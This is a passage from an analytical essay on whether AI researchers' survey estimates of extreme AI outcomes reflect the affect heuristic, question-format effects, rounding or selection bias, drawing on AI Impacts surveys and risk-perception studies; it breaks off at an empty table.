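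If the result is real, AI researchers should show a weaker inverse relation than the public, since they presumably do well on puzzles of this kind. But each correlation was based on one student's ratings of many activities, so the result doesn't show whether a group of careful thinkers would have a weaker correlation across people for a single technology.

### Explanations that don't depend on feelings

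The experiments establish that judgments of risk and benefit influence each other, but they are much less conclusive about why. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that one judgment affects the other by changing how people feel.

Alternatively, people may subtract some of the benefit when researchers ask them to rate risk, as Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) concluded in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*. They reanalyzed average ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities from an earlier survey of 175 people. They used regression, which estimates how much each attribute contributes to the risk rating when the others stay fixed. Items with higher expected deaths had higher risk ratings. But items that gave people more pleasure or brought larger economic gains had lower risk ratings, even after allowing for deaths and the threat to future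 generations.

On this view, someone who rates nuclear power as "not very risky" may believe accidents are quite likely but the electricity is worth it. The inverse relation would then reflect how people use the word "risky" more than what they believe. Efendic and colleagues similarly suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

The near-zero correlation in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data fits this explanation. They told participants to judge gross risks, without subtracting benefits, and defined risk as the risk of dying. The unhurried Australian students rated many of the same hazards on simple scales, and their average ratings of risk and benefit correlated at −0.75. The studies also differ in other ways, including their scales and choice of hazards, so the instructions may not explain the difference in correlations. But it seems plausible that clear instructions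 weaken the inverse relation.

The time-pressure experiment counts against deliberate netting, where people consciously subtract benefits from their risk ratings, since people in a hurry should do less of it. It doesn't rule out quick, habitual netting, but that would be hard to distinguish from the affect heuristic, because a rapid sense of whether a thing is good or bad on balance is close to what Slovic means by affect. Neither explanation easily accounts for the null result for low benefits. If people were netting, learning that a benefit is small should have raised their risk ratings.

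People might also be making reasonable inferences. A reactor that often breaks down is more dangerous and produces less electricity, so evidence of poor reliability should change both judgments. The text describing nuclear power as low-risk mentioned a good safety record and federal regulators at every plant. A reader could conclude that the industry is well run and therefore likely to deliver the promised benefits.

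Trust could produce the same pattern. Someone who trusts the companies and regulators behind a technology will expect fewer accidents and more benefits than someone who distrusts them. Risk and benefit ratings would then be negatively correlated across people, even if nobody had any feelings about the technology itself. This explanation works less well for the text about oil imports. The condition that included this text lowered risk ratings in the replication, although the text gave readers no information about how carefully nuclear plants are run.

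Memory is another possible explanation for the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. Efendic and colleagues cite research in which prompting people to recall examples of a hazard affected their risk judgments more than prompting feelings did. Memory and feelings may be hard to separate, though, because the examples people remember can carry feelings, as Finucane and colleagues point out.

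Direct evidence about mood is mixed. In their American sample, Efendic and colleagues found a somewhat stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit among people in a more pleasant mood. Earlier researchers had found a stronger inverse relation after putting people in a bad mood. Psychologists can explain either result after the fact, but together the two provide little support for a specific emotional mechanism.

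Which explanation is correct affects how we should interpret AI researchers' risk estimates. Suppose enthusiasts give lower extinction estimates than other researchers. If affect is responsible, the enthusiasts may be underestimating the danger because they like the technology. If they are netting, they may believe in the danger but not report all of it. If they are inferring both judgments from evidence that AI will be easy to control, their lower estimates may be reasonable.

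### What the affect heuristic predicts for the AI surveys

The affect heuristic predicts that, on the five-outcome question, researchers who give a higher probability to an extremely good outcome will tend to give a lower probability to an extremely bad one. It doesn't predict that any of them will give either outcome a probability of zero.

The correlations in the time-pressure experiment suggest how weak this tendency could be. The following estimates assume, for simplicity, that researchers' answers follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the two probabilities were unrelated, 25% of researchers would be above the median for both extremes. With a correlation of −0.12, the average among the unhurried students, the share would be about 23%. With −0.37, the average under time pressure, it would be about 19%, so even a fairly strong affect heuristic would leave many researchers above the median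 for both.

These figures are only illustrative, because participants in the experiments gave ratings, while respondents to the AI surveys give probabilities. A risk rating can combine the chance of harm, its severity, the number of people exposed and how frightening it seems. The five-outcome question specifies the severity, with human extinction as its example, and respondents estimate only how likely that outcome is. Two researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 2% could still rate AI differently, one calling it extremely risky because a 2% chance is intolerable and the other calling it moderately risky.

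People may rate benefits and risks on different scales. *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (Chambers, 2022) contains expert reviews of a plan to repeat the 1978 study. In one review, Katherine Fox-Glassman pointed out that people might judge risks by lives lost and benefits by economic value. A 6 for risk and a 6 for benefit would then not represent equal amounts. Probabilities of flourishing and extinction can be compared, because 10% means the same likelihood for both.

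Probabilities also leave less room for some of the rival explanations. People can easily take "risky" to mean "bad on balance", but would find it harder to subtract AI's benefits from the probability of human extinction. If this netting causes much of the inverse relation in ratings, the relation should be weaker in the surveys. But the surveys' probabilities of good and bad outcomes can't add up to more than 100%, which lowers the correlation between them. Ratings have no such limit, so a researcher can rate AI's risk and benefit both at 10 out of 10.

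An experiment like the second one by Finucane and colleagues would be a better test than the surveys. A team could show some researchers only evidence of AI's benefits, such as progress in medicine, and ask them for the probability of extinction before and after. The affect heuristic predicts that their estimates would fall. It also predicts that evidence of disappointing benefits would raise them, but the replication gives reason to doubt this. If people who come to expect less from a technology don't necessarily fear it more, that may help explain why researchers' hopes for an extremely good outcome could fade after 2019 without their median estimate for an extremely bad one rising above its 2016 level.

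## How question format shapes the reported probabilities

Because each respondent's five probabilities must total 100%, the probabilities of the two extreme outcomes will tend to be negatively correlated, whatever researchers feel about AI. If there were only two outcomes, the correlation would have to be −1, because one probability would always be 100% minus the other. With five, a respondent who raises one probability can lower any of the other four, so the effect on a given pair is weaker.

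### A baseline for answers that must total 100%

The Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for shares of a whole, gives a rough idea of how strong the effect is. In this model, each respondent independently draws a random positive amount for each of the five outcomes, then divides each amount by the total to get five shares. The amounts come from gamma distributions, a family of skewed distributions for positive quantities, with a common scale and a shape parameter α for each outcome. Because the amounts are independent, any correlation between the shares comes from the division.

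Let A be the sum of the five α values. The mean share of each outcome is its α divided by A. For two outcomes with mean shares *a* and *b*, the variances (a measure of how much the shares differ between respondents) are *a*(1 − *a*)/(A + 1) and *b*(1 − *b*)/(A + 1). Their covariance, which measures how the two shares vary together, is −*ab*/(A + 1). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation, and A + 1 cancels:

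*r* = −√( *ab* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) )

If the mean is 20% for an extremely good outcome and 10% for an extremely bad one, the correlation is −0.17. The 10% is close to the mean of 9% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the 20% is a plausible guess. Changing the 20% to 15% would give −0.14, and changing it to 25% would give −0.19.

A correlation of about −0.17 in the survey data would therefore be no evidence of the affect heuristic. Finucane and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.12 across students who had no time pressure and whose ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The sum constraint could easily affect the correlation as much as the feelings that psychologists would be looking for. A correlation near zero would suggest that something else makes the two expectations rise together, by enough to cancel the constraint's effect.

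The constraint also lowers the 29% benchmark for the share of 2023 respondents who would give at least a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome and at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. If we treat the answers as roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of −0.17 reduces the benchmark to about 26%.

An analyst could also remove the effect of the constraint by dividing each respondent's probability for the extremely bad outcome by what was left after their answer for the extremely good one. For example, a respondent who answers 20% for extremely good and 8% for extremely bad gives the bad outcome a tenth of the remaining 80%. One who answers 60% and 4% also gives it a tenth of what remains. In the Dirichlet model, this fraction doesn't depend on the answer for the extremely good outcome, so the right baseline for the correlation between the two would be zero.

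The Dirichlet model ignores the order of the outcomes. A researcher with good reasons to think AI will go well should assign more probability to both good outcomes and less to both bad ones, which would make the correlation between the extremes more negative than the model's baseline of −0.17. A correlation below that baseline would show that respondents lean towards one end of the scale or the other, but not whether feelings or arguments made them lean.

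### The pull towards 20%

The format can also make people appear to expect both extremes when they don't. In 2005, the decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probability judgments are biased towards an equal split among the categories a question lists, an effect called partition dependence. They suggested that people start by treating the categories as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. With five outcomes, an equal split is 20% each, well above most researchers' answers for an extremely bad outcome.

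A simple formula describes the effect:

reported probability = *w*/5 + (1 − *w*) × belief

Here *w* is the weight a respondent gives to the equal split. If *w* is 0, they report what they believe, and if it is 1, they answer 20% for every outcome. The table shows an invented respondent with a *w* of 0.25.

| Outcome | Belief | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 0% | 5% |
| On balance good | 50% | 42.5% |
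| More or less neutral | 40% | 35% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 12.5% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 5% |

This person thinks neither extreme can happen. In the survey results, however, they would count as an optimist who gives extinction a 5% chance.

The respondents who answered zero are a problem for this account. Under the formula, the lowest possible answer is *w*/5, so nobody with a *w* above 0 can report a zero. Yet AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%. In 2023, 36% gave zero to at least one of the two extremes. More generally, a respondent's *w* can't be more than five times their lowest answer. Someone who answered 1% for any outcome has a *w* of at most 0.05, which can't add more than one percentage point to their other answers. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome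 less than 5%, so their *w* must have been below 0.25.

It seems quite possible that people first rule out the outcomes they find absurd, and then spread their probability too evenly over the others. Partition dependence could then still distort the nonzero answers. But the zeros do show that many respondents who saw no real chance of extinction felt free to enter 0%, so the format can't have forced a 5% on everyone.

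Partition dependence also doesn't easily explain the higher answers. With a *w* of 0.25, a respondent who reports 10% must believe the probability is 6.7%, and one who reports 25% must believe it is 26.7%. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10%. A *w* of 0.25 could account for the answers of the 20% who gave between 5 and 10%, but not for those of this larger group. To turn a belief of zero into an answer of 10%, *w* would have to be 0.5, and the respondent couldn't then give any outcome less than 10% or more than 60%. The anonymized responses would show how many people's answers fit within those limits.

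Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, although even experts in decision analysis showed it. AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but this knowledge may not help them much with a question about its long-run effect on humanity.

If *w* were the same for everyone, partition dependence would change the averages without changing the correlation between the extremes. But *w* probably varies. Suppose that nobody believes in either extreme, and that half of respondents have a *w* of 0 and half have a *w* of 0.25. The first half answer 0% for both extremes and the second half answer 5% for both, so the two answers are positively correlated even though everyone has the same beliefs. This would counteract the negative correlation that the sum constraint produces, so a correlation near zero could result from the two distortions cancelling out.

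Listing an outcome also draws attention to it. When another survey used an open question to ask AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% gave priority to existential risks. This suggests that many researchers who give extinction a probability when a survey lists it would not have brought it up themselves. The result is compatible with a median of 5% for extinction, since someone can take a 5% risk seriously and still worry more about misinformation.

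### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People often give probabilities in multiples of 5 or 10, so someone who believes a probability is 3% may report it as 5%.

Rounding matters because the best-known figures from the 2023 survey count everyone who answered 5% or more. In that survey, 20% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably answered exactly 5%. If they were rounding to the nearest multiple of five, their actual beliefs could have been anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. The share of researchers who thought the chance was at least 5% could then be as low as 38%, instead of the reported 58%. The finding that nearly half of the optimists gave extinction at least a 5% chance is uncertain for the same reason.

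The same problem arises at 10%. In one passage, Grace and colleagues say that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction a chance "greater than 10%", but their abstract and chart count those who gave 10% or more. Many respondents probably answered exactly 10%, so the two shares could be quite different.

Members of the public also give round answers. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a survey of 395 Americans whose median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 years and 20% within 500 years. The 5% estimate for 100 years covers every possible cause, but AI researchers gave the same median for AI alone. Perhaps 5% is a conventional way to say that something is unlikely but worth taking seriously. Still, the public's estimates rose with the length of the period, so these respondents weren't just giving a stock number.

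An answer of 50% can be even less informative. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people sometimes use it to mean that they have no idea, as in the phrase "fifty-fifty". If 10% of respondents to a question about extinction did this, their answers would account for 5 points of the mean. If the overall mean were 16.2%, the mean among everyone else would be 12.4%. The median would change much less, which may partly explain why the mean and median are so far apart.

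On the five-outcome question, a respondent with no idea would naturally put about 20% on each outcome. Those answers would look like a strong expectation of both extreme benefits and extreme harms, but would express only ignorance. Some respondents must have answered without a view. The organizers acknowledged in the introduction to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that many questions involved substantial uncertainty, and asked for "current best guesses". The five-outcome question was compulsory in 2023, so even respondents with no view had to enter numbers.

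### Asking about extinction directly

AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment in a separate question, and the answers didn't have to add up to 100% with any others. Each respondent got one of several versions of the question at random, which differed in cause and time period. The table shows the results from Grace and colleagues, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Cause and period | 2022 | 2023 |
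|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655) |

The results hardly changed from 2022 to 2023, even though the 2022 groups were small. But the answers in the middle row are too high to be consistent with those in the top row. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet respondents' median and mean estimates for it were higher in both years. In 2023, the means differed by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

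Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Mentioning loss of control probably reminded respondents of a specific way things could go wrong, and a specific story often seems more likely than a general statement that includes it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error in 1983. AI researchers apparently make it too, although here it moved the mean by only a few points.

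The answers about the next 100 years have a lower mean than the answers without a time limit, as they should. The difference is small, which suggests either that respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century or that they paid little attention to the time limit.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace argues that the three versions together support a median of at least 5% for extinction from AI at any time. Her reasoning is that if a typical respondent gives 5% to a narrower event, a typical answer for the broader one should be no lower. This is a good argument against the worry that the 5% depends on one unusual wording. But it assumes that answers to the narrower questions aren't too high, and the middle row gives some reason to doubt that.

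The separate questions also give a rough test of partition dependence. The question in the top row has only two possible answers, extinction or no extinction, so an equal split would be 50% instead of 20%. If the equal split influences people, they should give higher answers to this question than to the five-outcome question. The mean was higher in 2023, at 16.2% compared with 9%. If respondents had the same beliefs in both cases, an average *w* of 0.24 would produce this difference.

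But if everyone had a *w* of 0.24, the median would also have risen, from 5% to about 12%. It stayed at 5%, so the difference in means must come mainly from respondents who gave high answers to the separate question. Some of them may have meant "fifty-fifty". Others may have thought that permanent disempowerment was likely but not "extremely bad", or may have found it easier to enter 60% when they didn't have to subtract it from the other outcomes. Only the five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but that difference should have had the opposite effect.

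Almost everyone who took the survey answered both the five-outcome question and one version of the extinction question. An analyst could therefore also check for an inverse relation by correlating people's answers for an extremely good outcome with their separate estimates of extinction, which would avoid the forced total of 100%. Consistent respondents would still be limited, since they couldn't give an extremely good outcome 80% and extinction 40%. But if this correlation were close to zero while the one within the five-outcome question was about −0.17, the forced total would probably explain the difference.

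### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of question format comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. Ezra Karger and co-authors asked college graduates for the probability that humanity will go extinct before 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, they showed participants ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

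If AI researchers responded to the odds format in the same way, hardly any of them would give extinction a 5% chance, and the headline figures would no longer show them expecting both extreme benefits and extreme harms. We still wouldn't know whether the people most hopeful about AI are also the most afraid of it, because a new format could lower everyone's estimates without changing their order.

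Karger and co-authors switched to odds and gave many examples of unlikely events at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more. In the online discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a post about the study, one commenter thought the examples would have the stronger effect. Participants may have used them as starting points, and the median answer was close to the odds of a baby becoming president. According to another comment, people usually see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages for events between 5 and 95%. On that view, the odds format would lower the estimates even with few examples. Someone in the discussion also called for repeating the test with experts, in case the median AI expert would say something like 1 in 50,000.

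In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that it is surprisingly extreme. She adds that even if the effect is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. This seems right, because examples of rare events can mislead people as easily as they can correct them. Knowing how often lightning kills people doesn't help us judge whether AI is a similarly rare danger.

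She also argues that if examples of rare events led people to better estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk should give lower ones, since they would have come across such examples. But 2023 respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. This is some evidence against the idea that a little reflection would make the 5% estimate disappear. However, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worried people have more reason to think about the subject, so we can't infer from this comparison how reflection changes a given person's estimate.

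Better evidence of how format affects AI researchers' answers comes from their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take to reach it. They gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Respondents also gave much later dates when asked about automating all occupations (50% by 2116) instead of all tasks (50% by 2047), although the two achievements sound almost the same.

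Format can change researchers' forecasts by a large amount, though a factor of two is far smaller than the factor of 750,000 that Karger and co-authors found. Researchers are used to working with numbers, which may protect them from some of that effect, but only a test with researchers could show how much.

### Who chose to answer

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so the results could be misleading if those people differed from the rest. Researchers who fear AI may have been more willing to respond. Researchers who think AI will be momentous, for good or ill, may also have been more willing, which matters more here because it would raise the averages for both extreme benefits and extreme harms.

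The table below shows how this might work, with 4,000 invented researchers divided equally among four views.

| View | Invited | Response rate | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High chance of both extremes | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| High chance of flourishing only | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| High chance of extinction only | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| High chance of neither | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

A quarter of the people invited expect both extreme benefits and extreme harms, but 37.5% of respondents do. The two expectations are unrelated among those invited and slightly negatively correlated (−0.07) among respondents. Non-response of this kind can therefore exaggerate how many researchers expect both extremes without making the two expectations look positively related.

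The size of the real effect is hard to estimate. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. Even then, about 20% of the field, instead of 40%, would give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano found such a large difference in response rates implausible because AI Impacts had presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

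*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted one of the AI Impacts questions about extinction for the audience of an event about AI risk. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, since these people chose to attend, but the paper lists other possible reasons. The audience chose from ranges instead of entering a number, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years of AI progress had passed between the surveys. Some people may also have picked the middle range to say that they didn't know.

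AI Impacts had little information about non-respondents at first. In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the survey's authors, said they had no data on selection bias and he couldn't think of a good way to measure it. Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey, suggested collecting demographic information about non-respondents.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents to the 2023 survey with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry responded at 61% of the overall rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69% and people in Asia at 84%. Women tended to give less extreme answers, so having too few of them raises the average probabilities of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Having too few respondents who had studied in Asia lowers both averages, because they gave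 a median of 15% to an extremely good outcome and 10% to extinction, compared with 10% and 5% for those from North America. People in industry were slightly more hopeful than academics about an extremely good outcome and about equally worried about extinction.

These differences in response rates between demographic groups seem too small to produce the main results. But researchers of the same age, sex and nationality can disagree about AI, so response rates could still differ by opinion.

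The AI Impacts FAQ more directly addresses whether people's opinions affected who responded. Questions about extinction do not seem to have driven many skeptics away, since 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace also notes that the median would still be 5% in the worst case, where the 5% who left were the least worried of all and the 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried of those who remained. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

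The strongest check for selection bias uses the respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people probably didn't take the survey out of concern about AI risk. Their median probability for extinction was also 5%, so the headline figure doesn't depend on a large turnout of worried specialists.

This check is less reassuring about the joint expectation, because it concerns the median for extinction and not the share of people who expect both extremes. That share could be sensitive to non-response even if the median isn't. Interest in the topic also seems to go with higher estimates for both extremes. In one of the preprint's tables, respondents who had thought more about the topic gave an extremely good outcome a median of 15%, compared with 10% for those who had thought less, and they gave higher estimates for extinction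 too. Another table in the preprint conflicts with the figures for the extremely good outcome, so those figures need checking against the raw data. If they are right, and interested people were more likely to respond, the survey overstates both expectations somewhat.

Some researchers decline surveys like this one because they object to them. In the 2024 survey, whose results AI Impacts released as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, people could follow a link to explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they expected such research to lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. People with this motive probably give extinction a low probability, but we can't tell from 12 replies how common they are.

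A better test would be to pay a random group of invitees far more than the usual $50, as Grace suggests. This should bring in people who care less about the topic. If they gave lower probabilities for both extremes than everyone else did, AI Impacts could estimate how much non-response had raised its figures.

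## How experts rate risks and benefits when asked separately

When experts rate AI's risks and benefits on separate scales, their answers don't have to add up to 100%, so the ratings test the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit more directly than the five-outcome question does. Comparing them with the public's ratings could also show whether people who know a technology well rely less on their feelings about it.

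### Toxicologists and financial analysts

Slovic and colleagues describe a survey in which members of the British Toxicological Society, despite their expertise, also tended to judge things less risky when they thought them more beneficial. In a second study, the toxicologists quickly rated 30 chemical items, such as benzene, aspirin and second-hand cigarette smoke, from bad to good. They then judged the risk of being exposed to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator.

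At such small doses, the risk should be close to zero for every chemical, so the toxicologists' feelings about a chemical shouldn't have affected their answers. Yet 95 of the 97 gave higher risk ratings to the chemicals they had rated as worse. The median correlation between feeling and risk, calculated across the chemicals for each toxicologist, was −0.50. Some toxicologists may have had a scientific reason, since anyone who thinks that carcinogens have no safe dose will see some risk in even a tiny exposure. This correlation doesn't involve benefit ratings, so it can't show whether the inverse relation between risk and benefit is weaker in toxicologists than in lay people.

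Yoav Ganzach's research on financial analysts, which Slovic and colleagues also describe, suggests that these judgments depend on how familiar people are with the particular thing they are judging. For unfamiliar stocks, analysts seemed to rely on a general attitude, and expected the stocks they thought good to have both high returns and low risk. For familiar stocks, their estimates of risk and return rose together, as they should if investors demand higher returns for taking more risk.

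It isn't clear which of these cases AI researchers resemble more. They know today's models well, but nobody has any experience of high-level machine intelligence. When judging its long-run effects, researchers may be more like analysts assessing a stock they have never followed.

### AI experts and the German public

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, which compares 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. A survey company recruited the public sample to resemble the country's population. The researchers found the experts through their own networks and by emailing authors and conference speakers, and 77 of the experts were from Germany. "Expert" is a loose label, since 62 of the 119 described themselves as well-informed or as having only basic knowledge.

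Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI improves our health" and "AI divides society". For each scenario, they rated the risk to themselves, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it if it came true. The researchers converted the six-point ratings to scores from −100 to +100.

On average, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 versus 35) and more benefit (15 versus −5). This would fit the affect heuristic if experts like AI more, but group averages can't show whether individuals who see less risk also see more benefit.

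Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.53 for the experts and −0.52 for the public. Neither figure is strong evidence that feelings drive the ratings, because people don't need a feeling to rate "AI improves our health" as more useful and less risky than "AI divides society". The same problem applies to the Swedish list, which included both cocaine and drinking water.

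Even with a correlation of that size, both groups rated many scenarios as risky and useful at once. The table shows how many scenarios had published average ratings above or below the midpoint of each scale.

| Average rating of the scenario | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risky and useful | 29 | 29 |
| Risky but not useful | 22 | 39 |
| Useful but not risky | 16 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

Two more scenarios had an expert average exactly in the middle of one scale. For the experts, "risky and useful" is the largest category. We would expect it to contain about 33 scenarios if risk and benefit were unrelated, so the inverse relation changes the count only slightly. The category includes AI that optimizes itself, AI that becomes part of the human body, and AI that prevents crimes. However, a scenario's averages could both be high without any one expert rating it as both risky and useful,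 as with the survey averages for flourishing and extinction.

### Comparing one expert with another

To see whether individual experts combine high risk with high benefit, we need the correlation across people. The researchers averaged each participant's ratings over the 15 scenarios and compared these personal averages:

| Correlation between risk and benefit | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Across scenarios | −0.53 | −0.52 |
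| Across people | −0.30 | −0.64 |

Experts who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, but the tendency was much weaker than among the public. Differences in perceived benefit account for about 9% of the variation in perceived risk among the experts and about 41% among the public. The experts' correlation of −0.30 (95% confidence interval −0.45 to −0.12) is imprecise because it comes from only 119 people, but even a correlation of −0.45 would be much weaker than the public's.

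AI experts who saw more risk tended to see less benefit, but the correlation of −0.30 still implies that about 20% of them were above the expert median for both, if the averages follow a bell-shaped distribution. The share would be 25% with no correlation, and it is about 14% with the public's correlation of −0.64.

The −0.30 correlation is stronger than the −0.12 that Finucane and colleagues found for unhurried students rating one hazard at a time. An average of 15 ratings contains less random error than a single rating and tends to give a stronger correlation, so the difference doesn't mean that AI experts depend more on their feelings than students do. The experts also answered quickly. Half of them finished the survey, which included 75 of these ratings, within nine and a half minutes, or less than eight seconds per rating. The researchers acknowledge that they probably captured emotional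 reactions more than careful thought.

The random choice of scenarios could also have created some of the correlation. An expert who got "AI is misused by criminals" and "AI divides society" would have a higher average risk rating and a lower average benefit rating than a colleague who got scenarios about health and sustainability, even if the two agreed about every scenario. This effect is probably small with 15 scenarios per person. The data are public, so anyone could check by calculating the correlation separately for each scenario.

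### Why the experts' correlation is weaker

Factors other than knowledge of AI may explain why the experts seemed to rely less on their feelings about it, since the two groups differed in many other ways. The experts were younger, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and presumably far better educated. They answered in English instead of German. They had also volunteered, whereas the public participants were survey panel members paid about one euro.

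A smaller study by the same team suggests that these other differences matter. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) used the same 71 scenarios with 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, again giving each person 15. They recruited participants through personal contacts and didn't pay them. Most participants had a university degree, but the team hadn't selected them for knowledge of AI.

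Across people, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.34 in the German group and −0.50 in the Chinese group. The German figure is close to the experts' −0.30 and far from the general public's −0.64. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the German group and the German public, but 52 people are too few to show how large the gap is. Young, educated volunteers may therefore share a trait with AI experts that weakens the correlation, and that trait may not be knowledge of AI. It could be cognitive reflection, which Skagerlund and colleagues linked to a weaker inverse relation, but neither group of volunteers was tested for it.

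The public may also include a wider mix of people whose backgrounds push the two ratings in opposite directions, but age and understanding of AI can explain only a small part of the −0.64 correlation. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* analyzes the same 1,100 Germans and reports that older people saw more risk (*r* = 0.20) and less benefit (*r* = −0.18), while people who said they understood AI well saw less risk (*r* = −0.18) and more benefit (*r* = 0.27). Variation in either trait would therefore make the correlation between risk and benefit more negative. Multiplying the two correlations for each trait gives the amount it could contribute, which is −0.04 for age and −0.05 for understanding of AI.

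### Whether one overall feeling could produce both ratings

The affect heuristic predicts that if one overall feeling is the only link between the risk and benefit ratings, the correlation between them should equal the product of their separate correlations with that feeling.

The survey did not measure feeling separately, but it asked how positive or negative a development would be, which is fairly close. Among the experts, this overall rating correlated across people at −0.42 with risk and 0.71 with benefit. The product of these two correlations is −0.30, which matches the actual correlation between risk and benefit. For the public, the two correlations were −0.75 and 0.87. Their product is −0.65, and the actual correlation between risk and benefit was −0.64.

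The match is striking, and we would expect it if experts have the same kind of overall feeling as the public but depend on it less, though it doesn't prove this. Participants gave the overall rating last, so they may have based it on the risks and benefits they had just considered, rather than the other way around. The match would then be a coincidence, but three correlations can't rule that out.

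The researchers used regression to separate the effects of risk and benefit on the overall rating. If two experts saw the same benefit in AI but one rated its risk 10 points higher, that expert's overall rating would be only about 2 points lower, compared with 3.6 points for members of the public. A 10-point difference in benefit matters much more, changing the overall rating by about 6 points among experts and 7 among the public.

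*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* concludes from results like these that experts discount risk more than the public does. This holds only for comparisons across people. Across scenarios, 10 extra points of risk lower the overall rating by 4.8 points among experts and 5.0 among the public, so experts mark down a riskier use of AI about as much as the public does. But experts who see a lot of risk in AI as a whole aren't much more negative about it than their colleagues. Many seem able to think that AI is dangerous without disliking it, which would help explain how a researcher can be an optimist and still give extinction a 5% chance.

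### What the experts meant by risk

Participants had to decide for themselves whether a high risk meant a likely harm or a severe one. The experts' average risk rating was 31 for "AI destroys humanity", compared with 70 for "AI independently writes news" and 78 for "AI is misused by criminals".

The experts gave the extinction scenario a modest risk rating, lower than that of automated journalism, probably because they didn't expect it to happen. On average, they rated its likelihood at −76, the lowest of the 71 scenarios. They must still have considered it worse than automated journalism, since their overall rating of it was −81, among the lowest of all. The public rated both its likelihood and its risk higher, at −20 and 42.

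The experts' risk ratings therefore seem to depend on likelihood as well as severity. The question also concerned personal risk within a decade, whereas the AI Impacts surveys cover long-run effects on humanity. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but they omitted those answers because they were so similar to the ones about personal risk.

The scenario closest to high-level machine intelligence is probably "AI is ahead of humans in its abilities". Experts gave it 10 for risk and 46 for benefit, while the public gave it 43 and 10. Experts were much more worried by "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", which they gave 44 for risk and −33 for benefit. Because of the wording, participants think about the benefits of very capable AI in one scenario and the dangers in the other. An expert who believes that such AI would bring great benefits and might escape control would therefore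 rate the first scenario as useful and the second as dangerous. Risk and benefit ratings would then be inversely related across scenarios, even though the expert's view is consistent.

### Why a question about the balance can't settle it

Many surveys ask only whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or whether the respondent is more hopeful or more worried. The answer depends on the difference between expected benefit and expected harm, so someone who expects little of either can give the same answer as someone who expects a lot of both.

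The experts' average ratings of individual scenarios illustrate this:

| Scenario | Risk | Benefit | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
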